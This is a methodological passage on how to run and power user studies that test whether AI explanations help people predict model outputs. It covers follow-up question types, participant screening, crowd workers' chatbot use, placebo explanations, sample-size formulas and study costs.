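In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. Everyone had to answer every item. The procedure resembles Hase and Bansal's two-round counterfactual test.

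In one item, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation was that the Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to the standard size, shape and weight. This modification removes the first reason, so a participant had to judge which reason would affect GPT-4's new answer more.

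Each original question had seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit:

- A presupposition flip adds a condition that changes an assumption, as in the bowling example.
- Lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car.
- Scalar adjustment changes a word for quantity or degree, for example from "all birds" to "some birds".
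- Contextualization adds a relevant fact, such as that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger.

The table shows simulation accuracy, with 100 responses per row in each phase.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 points |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
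| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

#### Is the improvement real?

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and machine judges. The machine judges gained much more, but their predictions agreed with the human ones only about 60% of the time. Overall, people gave about 14 more correct answers out of 700 with explanations than without, which cut their errors by roughly 5%.

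Hong and Roth do not give a confidence interval for this gain, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation that is not in their paper. If all 700 responses in each phase are independent, the margin of error at the 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.051$$

The interval runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, which is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss. The margin of error for each kind of follow-up question is at least twice as large, so even the 6-point gain from contextualization could easily be due to chance.

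Participants saw the same questions in both phases, so an analysis that paired their responses could give a narrower interval. How much narrower depends on how many predictions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which Hong and Roth do not report. A net gain of 14 correct predictions would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions changed in total. However, the responses came from 28 people and 50 original questions, so they were not fully independent, which is a reason to expect a wider interval.

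Participants' average confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on Hong and Roth's scale, where 3 means "moderately confident" and 4 means "confident". They were still wrong 37% of the time. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the same questions again. Explanations could also make people feel they understand the model without helping them predict it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

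#### How participants used the explanations

The written reasons suggest that explanations helped most when they contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read that certain US programmes give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students and correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether schools guarantee lunch.

Participants were often unsure when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. One had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but could not tell what GPT-4 would answer once a condition had changed. Explanations also misled some participants, who abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that turned out not to matter, such as a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs.

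Hong and Roth chose these cases to illustrate patterns and did not count how often each occurred. The reasons participants gave also show only what they thought they were doing. A participant might quote the explanation to support a guess they would have made anyway.

### How the choice of questions decides the result

An explanation can add little when the follow-up question is nearly the same as the original. Hong and Roth found that many participants expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer, and were often right. GPT-4 changed its answer on 35% to 40% of the questions made by contextualization, lexical substitution and scalar adjustment, and on 50% to 53% of the other four kinds. If these rates also apply to the 50 questions in the human study, always predicting the same answer would score 60% to 65% on the first three kinds and about 50% on the rest. The first three are also the kinds on which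 participants scored at least 76% before they saw an explanation.

On presupposition flips, by contrast, participants scored only 36% without explanations, well below chance. GPT-4 wrote these questions with instructions to reverse the original answer, and the participants' guidelines mentioned that a reversed condition might lead to the opposite answer. Participants may have expected the answer to change more often than it did. The choice of questions could therefore change a study's conclusion, from people being unable to predict GPT-4 at all if it used only presupposition flips to their hardly needing explanations if it used only scalar adjustments.

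Follow-up questions that differ too much from the original question test knowledge of the world. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model says that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so they would not balance on a scale. The follow-up asks whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not give. A participant can therefore understand the comparison and still predict the wrong answer.

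Chen and colleagues included this among the worked examples they gave to the models that wrote the follow-up questions, so it may have encouraged similar questions. The researchers accepted the problem because checking what the model knows about every such fact would take too long. Using only follow-ups whose necessary facts appear in the explanation would reduce the problem, but these would cover fewer of the questions a user might ask.

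Whether the question writer sees the explanation also matters. Chen and colleagues' prompt included the explanation, while the prompt that Hong and Roth print includes only the original question and the yes-or-no answer. This may help explain why Hong and Roth's participants gained almost nothing on the questions written by language models. An explanation about the shape of bowling pins is unlikely to help with a question about how many Oscars Dustin Hoffman has won. Neither approach can replace the other, because questions based on the explanation test whether its claims are reliable, while questions written without it test whether it covers what people want to know.

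Random edits to inputs require no question writer but often produce unnatural text, as Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews showed. Mayne and colleagues found that an existing method for altering one feature at a time produced hypothetical breast cancer patients with medically inconsistent features. They also argue that changing a single feature cannot test whether an explanation conveys how several factors work together.

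Mayne and colleagues take both inputs from real data. For example, they pair two heart patients whose records differ in no more than two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Both patients are plausible, and they are similar enough for the explanation of one diagnosis to be relevant to the other. The study tested only machine simulators, but people could do the same task, and few lay participants would know enough cardiology to rely on their own knowledge. But the method requires a large table of records with comparable features, so it cannot easily produce follow-ups to questions about Aristotle or hummingbirds.

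### Following a model's reasoning text

Some newer models write a long reasoning text before every answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones. The task is related to simulation, but participants did not predict the model's final answer.

The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 simple arithmetic problems. Levy and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. The model always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not explain the change.

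Each of the 80 participants answered 50 questions. They saw a target sentence, four earlier sentences, and the version of the target that the model wrote when the influential one of the four was removed. They had to choose which one that was. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

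In one question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is a sentence in which the model only proposes to break the problem down step by step, though many readers would choose the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length. Removing that earlier sentence may change nothing, because the sprint length is still in the original problem.

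The test is strict because sentences can be redundant. When two sentences carry the same information, the model's answer may depend on having one of them, but either will do. Removing them one at a time would then show no influence from either. The result is good evidence that people cannot identify the effect of a single sentence by reading the text, but they might still learn enough from reading it to predict the model's answers to new problems.

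## Participants: recruitment, differences between people and unreliable responses

A simulatability gain depends on the participants as well as the explanation. Some know the subject better than others, some hardly try, and some have a chatbot answer the questions. Researchers can limit these problems by choosing whom to recruit and whose answers to count, but each choice also changes what the result applies to.

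### Students, crowd workers and experts

Testing students in person gives researchers the most control. Hase and Bansal paid their undergraduates $15 an hour, and an experimenter guided each one through the test in a series of spreadsheets. The students first had to pass a test on the procedure and on the explanation method they would see. Two failed it, and a third finished so quickly that Hase and Bansal discarded that student's data. Close supervision suits explanations that take some teaching, such as anchors. The results apply best to people with similar training. Someone who has never taken a statistics course might learn less from the same explanations.

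Crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but written instructions have to replace the experimenter. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants from Mechanical Turk answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent, and earned $5 for about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour. The team first ran several pilots with a total of 54 people. Because the pilots took longer than expected and some answers were careless, the team raised the pay, added a quiz and rewrote the introduction to the explanations.

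Crowd workers do not represent the general public. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), which surveyed German residents through Prolific, warns that its participants are probably younger, more left-wing and better educated than the population. This matters more for estimating how well the public would understand an explanation than for comparing two explanations, where random assignment spreads the same kinds of people across the groups.

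Studies of professional use need professionals, who are scarce and expensive. Chen, Plumb and colleagues, in *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, give the example of testing whether explanations help machine-learning engineers find faults in a model's training data, which requires recruiting many engineers. Researchers often recruit through personal contacts instead. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recruited lawyers through school alumni. *MARG* (2024), which tested programs that review scientific papers, relied on nine volunteers from one research organisation. Each volunteer rated many comments, and the analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others, but nine colleagues are still a narrow sample of researchers. Volunteers have no financial reason to rush, but they may know the researchers and want the study to succeed.

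### Why people's scores differ

Background knowledge affects how people respond to explanations. In *EvalxNLP* (2025), a test of software for comparing explanation methods, participants with less experience of language processing rated the tool higher on most criteria. However, the study had only 20 participants and collected ratings rather than predictions. When Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict the activity of single units in a network, experts did no better than lay participants. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of machine learning, because people who recognise the right answer are tempted to give it instead of predicting the model's answer.

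Lack of effort makes a useful explanation look weaker. If a share $r$ of participants click at random in both conditions, the study will measure

$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)\,G$$

where $G$ is the gain among people who try. When one participant in five clicks at random, a true gain of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, had 656 workers on Mechanical Turk predict an image classifier's outputs, and excluded 25 who averaged less than a second per trial. This share of about 4% is a minimum, since people can also click at random at a normal pace.

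Participants also differ in how much they remember. Hase and Bansal's forward test depended on memory, but they did not measure how much forgetting lowered accuracy. Researchers could measure this by letting a random half of the participants keep the examples on screen.

Practice can raise scores even when participants see no explanations. In Colin and colleagues' study of huskies and wolves, participants who saw no heat maps improved by about 10 percentage points between the first and second sessions. They had seen five more examples by then, so both practice and the new information could have helped.

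Fatigue lowers scores, and the order of the items can hide it. Silva and colleagues kept their questions in a fixed order, so low scores on a question near the end could reflect either fatigue or a difficult question. Yang and colleagues gave each person 150 trials in a random order, which stops the same items from always coming last but does not prevent fatigue.

### Predicting one's own answer

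People often predict that a model will answer as they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. On each trial of their study, participants saw a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one "the robot" would choose. They knew the robot sometimes made mistakes, but not that it was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. Someone who recognised every object and assumed the robot did too would predict all of its correct outputs and none of its mistakes, and so score 33%.

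One group saw only the photograph and the labels. Another also saw heat maps and two example photographs for each label. A method called Bayesian teaching chose the examples by simulating a learner and picking those that would lead the learner to the classifier's output.

| | Correct outputs predicted | Mistakes predicted | All outputs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
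| Examples and heat maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The first group's results resemble belief projection, and the effect of the objects' familiarity is further evidence of it. Seven other people had judged whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. On pairs these people found easy, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct outputs and worse at predicting its mistakes. The group without explanations never saw any of the classifier's outputs, so the true label was the most sensible guess, and the results need not mean that participants reasoned badly.

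Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced belief projection. A rough calculation from the averages, which is not in their paper, suggests that participants mainly became more willing to predict a mistake, and not much better at telling which outputs would be wrong. Without explanations, the odds that they chose the true label were 5.8 to 1 when the classifier was right and 2.1 to 1 when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.8. With explanations, the odds were 3.7 to 1 and 1.3 to 1, a ratio of 2.9.

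This willingness raised their scores because two-thirds of the outputs were mistakes. If the classifier had been right on 90% of the photographs and participants had answered in the same way, they would have scored about 80% without explanations and 75% with them.

### Screening, pay and exclusions

A comprehension test removes people who have misunderstood the task. Silva and colleagues asked five questions about the instructions and removed anyone who got one wrong. They did this before assigning participants to an explanation, which is the safer order. If the test covers the explanation, as Hase and Bansal's did, more people may fail in groups whose explanation method is hard to understand, and those who remain could be more able than participants in the other groups. A strict test also makes the sample less like ordinary users, some of whom would misunderstand the explanation.

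Screening costs money even when people do not qualify. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a survey that paid £0.15 for a one-minute screening questionnaire and £0.75 for the main part, which took about five minutes. At those rates, if one person in four qualified, screening would add £0.60 to the cost of each participant.

An attention check is an item that anyone following the task can complete correctly, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. It takes little time, but careful participants sometimes fail, and passing one check does not prove that someone paid attention throughout.

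A bonus for each correct prediction gives participants a reason to try, but it can quickly exceed the basic pay. Yang and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes. At five cents per correct prediction, someone who got half of the study's 150 trials right would earn another $3.75. A bonus also rewards participants who find the answers by other means, such as asking a chatbot.

Time limits involve a similar compromise. A maximum discourages participants from leaving the task or looking things up, but it disadvantages explanations that take longer to read. A minimum screens out participants who click through too quickly. Yang and colleagues set a minimum of one second, which was lenient given that participants averaged about six seconds per trial, but a stricter one might have excluded people who found the task easy.

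Researchers should set rules for excluding participants before they see the results, because otherwise they may unintentionally choose exclusions that favour their own method. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer in advance, including what kind of evaluators will take part, how they will be trained and how quality will be checked. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) recommends discussing what background the task requires and whether the participants had it. A fixed rule may fail to exclude someone who was careless in an unforeseen way, but researchers can report the result both with and without that person.

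*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that even when individual responses are unreliable, suitable statistics can still show which of two systems is better, and it recommends Schuff and colleagues (2023) as an introduction to user studies in language processing. This argument holds for noise that affects all groups alike, but statistics cannot easily correct for differences between groups caused by screening or by participants' use of chatbots.

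### Placebo explanations

Seeing a chart may change people's answers, whatever the chart shows. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* with a placebo chart of random weights that looked exactly like a real explanation.

The study's 796 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, each saw ten pairs of models that estimated the nightly price of Airbnb listings. They judged which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings, but did not predict the models' outputs. For each model, they saw one prediction, its error and a bar chart of the most important features. One group saw random weights. Two groups saw the weights of linear models fitted by ridge and lasso, methods that keep the weights small. The fourth group saw SHAP values, which divide a complex model's prediction among its features.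 Half of each group saw models with 19 numerical features, and the rest saw models with eight additional features.

| Models shown | Random weights | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| 27 features | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

People shown random weights as a placebo reached 60.2% accuracy on the models with more features, where guessing would give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right on five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which closely matches the placebo results. SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than the placebo.

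Even those 9 points are uncertain, because each group judged different models. On the data with 27 features, the two SHAP models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. A larger difference may be easier to notice. With 19 features, the ridge models scored 0.45 and 0.44, so participants had almost no difference to detect.

Dinu and colleagues also estimated how much the results varied between people and between items, with a model from educational testing:

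$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{person}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + X\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a participant's ability, $\beta$ is how easy the item is, and $X\theta$ covers everything else, including the explanation, the participant's education and how many trials they had already done. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns the total into a probability. Items varied more than participants did. A study that tests many participants on a few items can therefore give a misleading result if those items happen to suit one explanation.

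Simulatability studies can also use placebo explanations. Nguyen used randomly highlighted words, and Colin and colleagues used maps that did not depend on the model. A placebo requires an extra group of participants, because the study still needs a group that sees no explanations. Otherwise, if the random highlights mislead people, a real explanation will look helpful merely because it does less harm.

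### Crowd workers who use language models

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first measurements of how often crowd workers use language models. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts for $1 each, and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. With so few summaries, even the lower estimate had a confidence interval from 20% to 45%. However, the classifier did not flag any of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

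In a larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to stop workers from using language models. They first estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used one, then divided 720 others among nine combinations of instructions and obstacles. Asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy it, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had little effect.

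These measures had disadvantages. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written, those from workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs that someone has used a chatbot. Asking people afterwards whether they used one is unreliable. There was strong evidence against 31 workers, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly short completion time, but only 11 of them admitted using a chatbot.

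Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so these rates probably do not apply to tasks in which participants click on one of two pictures. Participants are more likely to use a language model when they make predictions about text, especially if they also have to explain their reasoning in writing.

#### Automated participants in 2025 and 2026

Some programs can also complete surveys without a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes one, presented by the political scientist Sean Westwood in 2025, that gave answers that looked human and evaded detection. This shows that such programs can get into surveys, but it doesn't show how often they do.

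Checks on Prolific have found few bots. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues (2026), in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used Prolific's own authenticity check on 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. The check rated more than 97% of each group as highly authentic and flagged only two possible bots, both in the UK. A separate test, reCAPTCHA, flagged 15 people in the US and one in the UK. The two tools gave different results for the US, and neither shows for certain who was a bot.

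Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about contaminated surveys are exaggerated and confuse separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet", and two of the study's authors also work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved, called the analysis rigorous but said organised fraud by people, sometimes using language models, is a broader problem. The psychologist Leib Litman likewise found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who filled in surveys for money.

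*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also reports that researchers routinely approve such submissions. This weakens the common practice of filtering participants by approval rate, because people whose chatbot answers are always approved will have a high rate. *Hybrid Panels*, for example, accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks.

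A person who reads the questions and pastes them into a chatbot is harder to catch than an automated program, because the person can watch a video, pass reCAPTCHA and connect from a home computer. Software that analyses writing can help if the study collects text. *Generative Gap Filling* ran 456 written comments through such a detector, which classified all of them as entirely human. This result does not show that chatbot use has fallen since 2023, because the task, the participants and the detector were all different.

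### Measuring a machine by mistake

When some participants in a simulatability study ask a chatbot for predictions, the study partly measures how well a machine can use the explanation. This may greatly inflate the result, since the machine judges in Hong and Roth's study gained much more from explanations than people did. Suppose people gain 2 percentage points and a language model gains 15. If 30% of the predictions come from the language model, the measured gain will be 5.9 points, almost three times the gain for people.

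An explanation can appear to work even when it helps neither people nor chatbots predict a model's outputs. Suppose people predict 60% of outputs correctly and a chatbot predicts 80%, with or without the explanation. Reading explanations takes effort, so 30% of the people who see them might use the chatbot, compared with 10% of those who don't. The two groups would score 66% and 62%, and the explanation would appear to add 4 points.

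When the model being explained is a popular chatbot, participants can ask it the test question and copy its answer. Scores would then rise towards 100% both with and without explanations, leaving less room for explanations to improve them. Researchers can make copying harder by using a model that the public cannot access, or by asking participants about the model's internal units instead of its answers.

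Supervised sessions prevent most of these problems, but few researchers can test hundreds of people in person. Researchers who recruit online could also run a small supervised group on the same items and check whether both groups show a similar gain. Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals extended about nine points in either direction, so with a supervised group the size of theirs, researchers could detect only a large discrepancy.

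## Sample size, cost and how much one study can cover

The cost of a simulatability study grows with the number of conditions and the number of people each condition needs. Detecting a small gain takes thousands of responses, and each extra dataset or explained model multiplies the number of groups. Researchers therefore have to choose between testing a few conditions precisely and testing many roughly.

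### How many responses one comparison needs

Suppose people predict 65% of a model's outputs correctly without an explanation, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 70%. Two groups will rarely score exactly the same even if the explanation does nothing. Researchers therefore usually count a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting a gain that is real. This chance is the study's power, and 80% is a common target. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

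$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent responses. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies without and with the explanation, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a rise from 65% to 70%, the answer is about 1,370. A rise of 10 points needs only about 330 responses per group, while a rise of 3 points needs about 3,900.

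Small studies can miss real gains. Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals extended roughly nine points in either direction. A study with that precision has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 13 points, but only about a 20% chance of finding a significant improvement if the true gain is 5 points. If it does find one, the estimate will be at least nine points, almost double the true gain.

Narrowing the intervals to ±3 points would take nine times as much data, because their width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The study would need 351 tests instead of 39, and about 19,500 responses instead of 2,166. If each test took an hour, participants' pay would total only about $5,300, but supervising the tests one at a time would take an experimenter almost nine weeks of full-time work.

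### Answers from the same person

The formula assumes independent responses, but 32 answers from one person are not independent. Someone who has understood the task will do better than average on most items, and someone who has misunderstood it will do worse. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in responses that comes from such differences between participants. If each person gives $m$ responses, researchers have to multiply the sample by

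$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 32 responses per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55. This raises the number of responses needed from 1,370 to about 3,500, which takes 110 people per group.

Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, and it can differ between groups in the same study. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked people whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. Each group had 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who each answered 15 test questions. Accuracy was 69.4% with LIME (95% interval ±12.4 points) and 48.6% without an explanation (±5.6 points).

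If the 300 responses in the LIME group had been independent, its interval would have been ±5.2 points. The actual interval is wider, which implies a correlation of about 0.33, compared with almost zero in the group without explanations. These correlations are rough calculations that do not appear in the paper, but they fit the researchers' view that many but not all participants learned to use LIME.

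An explanation that only some people can use makes participants' accuracy vary more, which raises the correlation between answers from the same person. Researchers who estimate this correlation from a pilot without explanations may therefore plan too small a study. If the correlation is 0.05 without the explanation and 0.33 with it, detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% takes about 290 people per group, instead of the 110 needed if it were 0.05 in both groups.

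Each question added per person reduces the required group size by less than the one before. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, doubling the questions from 32 to 64 reduces the required group from 110 people to 90, and no number of questions can reduce it below 69.

### The price of a full comparison

Consider a study with five explanation methods and a control group, two datasets and two explained models. If each person sees one condition, it needs 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 groups. With 110 people in each, that makes 2,640 people and 84,480 predictions. The total cost is

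$$C = \frac{GN}{1-x} \times \frac{s + mt}{60} \times w \times (1+f)$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $N$ is the number of people in each whose data the researchers keep. The share of people they pay but later exclude is $x$. Instructions and training take $s$ minutes, and each of the $m$ predictions takes $t$ minutes. The hourly pay is $w$, and the recruitment platform adds a fee equal to a share $f$ of that pay.

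The example below uses these assumptions:

- Instructions, examples and checks take 9 minutes and each prediction takes 30 seconds, so a session lasts 25 minutes.
- Participants earn $12 an hour, as in Silva and colleagues' study, or $5 a session.
- The platform charges a fee of one third of the pay, which brings the cost to $6.67 per person.
- Researchers exclude 10% of participants after paying them.

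The researchers then have to recruit about 2,930 people, at a cost of $19,600. Platform fees vary, and each difference of 10 percentage points changes the total by about $1,500. Exclusions can change it much more. Lage and colleagues discarded about 60% of their participants, and at that rate the total would rise to $44,000 if everyone received full pay. None of these figures includes pilots, staff time or building the interface.

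Sample size and cost depend most on the correlation and the size of the gain. The table shows the number of people in each group, followed by the total cost of 24 groups. All gains are from a baseline of 65% accuracy.

| Gain to detect | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14 ($2,500) | 26 ($4,600) | 42 ($7,500) | 74 ($13,200) |
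| 5 points | 57 ($10,100) | 110 ($19,600) | 176 ($31,300) | 310 ($55,100) |
| 3 points | 159 ($28,300) | 310 ($55,100) | 498 ($88,500) | 874 ($155,400) |

Even the $19,600 version is too small for some questions. It compares each of the five methods with a control on four combinations of dataset and model, which makes 20 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each comparison to 0.0025, so each group needs 209 people and the cost rises to $37,200. Ranking the methods is also expensive, because distinguishing a method that raises accuracy to 70% from one that raises it to 73% takes about 280 people per group, even without a correction.

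Researchers can save money by measuring only each method's average gain across the four combinations. Then 28 people per group are enough, because each method has 112 people in total, and the cost falls to about $5,000. But an average can hide important differences, such as the one between Colin and colleagues' results for wolves and for foxes.

With a correlation of 0.05 and the timings assumed above, the study would cost least with 18 or 19 predictions per session. That would be about 7% cheaper than with 32 predictions per session, but it would need 142 people per group.

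Leaving out the control groups, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, recommend including, would save only about $3,300.

### Why few test items limit precision

More participants cannot make up for too few test items when an explanation helps much more with some items than with others. The variance of the estimated gain has roughly two parts:

$$\text{Var}(G) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{v}{N}$$

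Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across items, $K$ is the number of items, and $v$ covers the variation that shrinks as the number of people, $N$, grows. Adding people does not reduce the part that depends on $\tau$.

If the gain varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval with 16 items extends at least 7.4 points in either direction, even with a million participants. With 32 items, the minimum is 5.2 points, and reducing it to three points takes at least 96 items.

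Hase and Bansal gave everyone who worked on a dataset the same items. This made the comparison between methods fairer, because no group had easier items than another, but they note that it also reduced the information each extra test added. A version with intervals of three points would therefore need many more items as well as nine times as many responses. One way to use more items is to give each participant a different random selection from a large pool. Chance differences in difficulty between the groups' items then tend to average out as the groups grow.

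Large numbers of participants can make this problem easy to overlook. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment had 1,250 participants, but its evidence on how people correct a model's errors came from two unusual apartments. It measured responses to those two apartments precisely but gave much less information about unusual apartments in general, which is one reason the later experiments with other prices and apartments were useful.

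#### Resampling people and items

Researchers who want to generalise to new people and new items have to account for variation in both. Hase and Bansal did this with a bootstrap. They randomly sampled participants and items with replacement, so any of them could be drawn more than once, and calculated the gain from the sampled participants' responses to the sampled items. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval.

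This procedure works poorly with very few people. Hase and Bansal aimed for at least three full tests for each pairing of method and dataset, then assigned the remaining participants to the Composite method. With three people, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times, and the procedure underestimates the variance between people by about a third on average. The true uncertainty may therefore have been even greater than those wide intervals suggest.

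#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the variation directly. Researchers can start from the terms for ability and easiness in Dinu and colleagues' model, written here as $a_i$ for person $i$ and $b_j$ for item $j$, and add the effect of the explanation:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \mu + a_i + b_j + (\gamma + d_j)E$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, and $E$ is 1 if the person has an explanation and 0 otherwise. The average effect of the explanation is $\gamma$, and $d_j$ is how much the effect on item $j$ differs from that average.

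Without $d_j$, the analysis assumes that an explanation shifts every item equally on the logit scale, so the confidence interval for the average effect will be too narrow if the effect varies between items. If each person sees several conditions, the effect can also vary between people, and the model needs a similar term for each person.

These models also combine information across groups. Hase and Bansal used one to estimate accuracy before people saw explanations. This moved unusually low group averages towards the overall average, which matters because a group with a low first score may have been unlucky and would then tend to improve on a second test without any help. They also checked whether this could explain their largest gains, and found that the groups with those gains had started above the overall average or within 1.15 points of it.

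### Testing the same people in several conditions

In a between-subject design, differences in ability between the groups add noise. A within-subject design avoids most of this noise by comparing people with themselves. Rong and colleagues found that, of 97 papers that tested explanations with people, slightly more than 55% used between-subject designs, about 30% used within-subject designs, and about 15% combined the two.

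Between-subject studies in the survey usually had at least 30 participants. A study of 30, with two groups of 15, 32 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.05, could reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more.

A within-subject design needs far fewer people. Suppose each person predicts half of the $m$ items with explanations and half without, and the explanation helps everyone equally. The total number of people is then about

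$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 4(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m\,(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single response, about 0.22 in this example. With 32 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs 82 people to detect a rise from 65% to 70%, compared with 220 in two separate groups. The saving increases with the correlation. At 0.20, a within-subject design needs 69 people and a between-subject design needs 620.

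A within-subject design reduces the required sample size less if an explanation helps some people more than others, because this variation does not cancel out when each person is compared with themselves. If the gain has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, the within-subject study at a correlation of 0.05 needs 113 people instead of 82. Chen, Johnson and colleagues' results for LIME suggest that these differences can be large.

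The main risk of testing the same people with and without explanations is carry-over. People who have learned something about a model from its explanations still know it when they move to the items without explanations. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 65% to 70%, half of the participants see them first, and those participants keep half of the gain in the second round. Average accuracy without explanations is then 66.25%, so the measured gain falls from 5 points to 3.75. Detecting this smaller gain takes almost 80% more people.

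This problem disappears if everyone predicts without explanations first, but practice may then raise the second score. Using a different model in each round prevents people from carrying over what they know about the first model, though they may still get better at the task. Researchers must also either choose two models that are about equally predictable or vary which one comes with explanations.

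A mixed design keeps the control group separate. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Dominguez and colleagues in which some people saw no explanations and the others saw several kinds. The control group could not carry over anything from an explanation, but for the others, seeing one kind could still affect how they responded to another.

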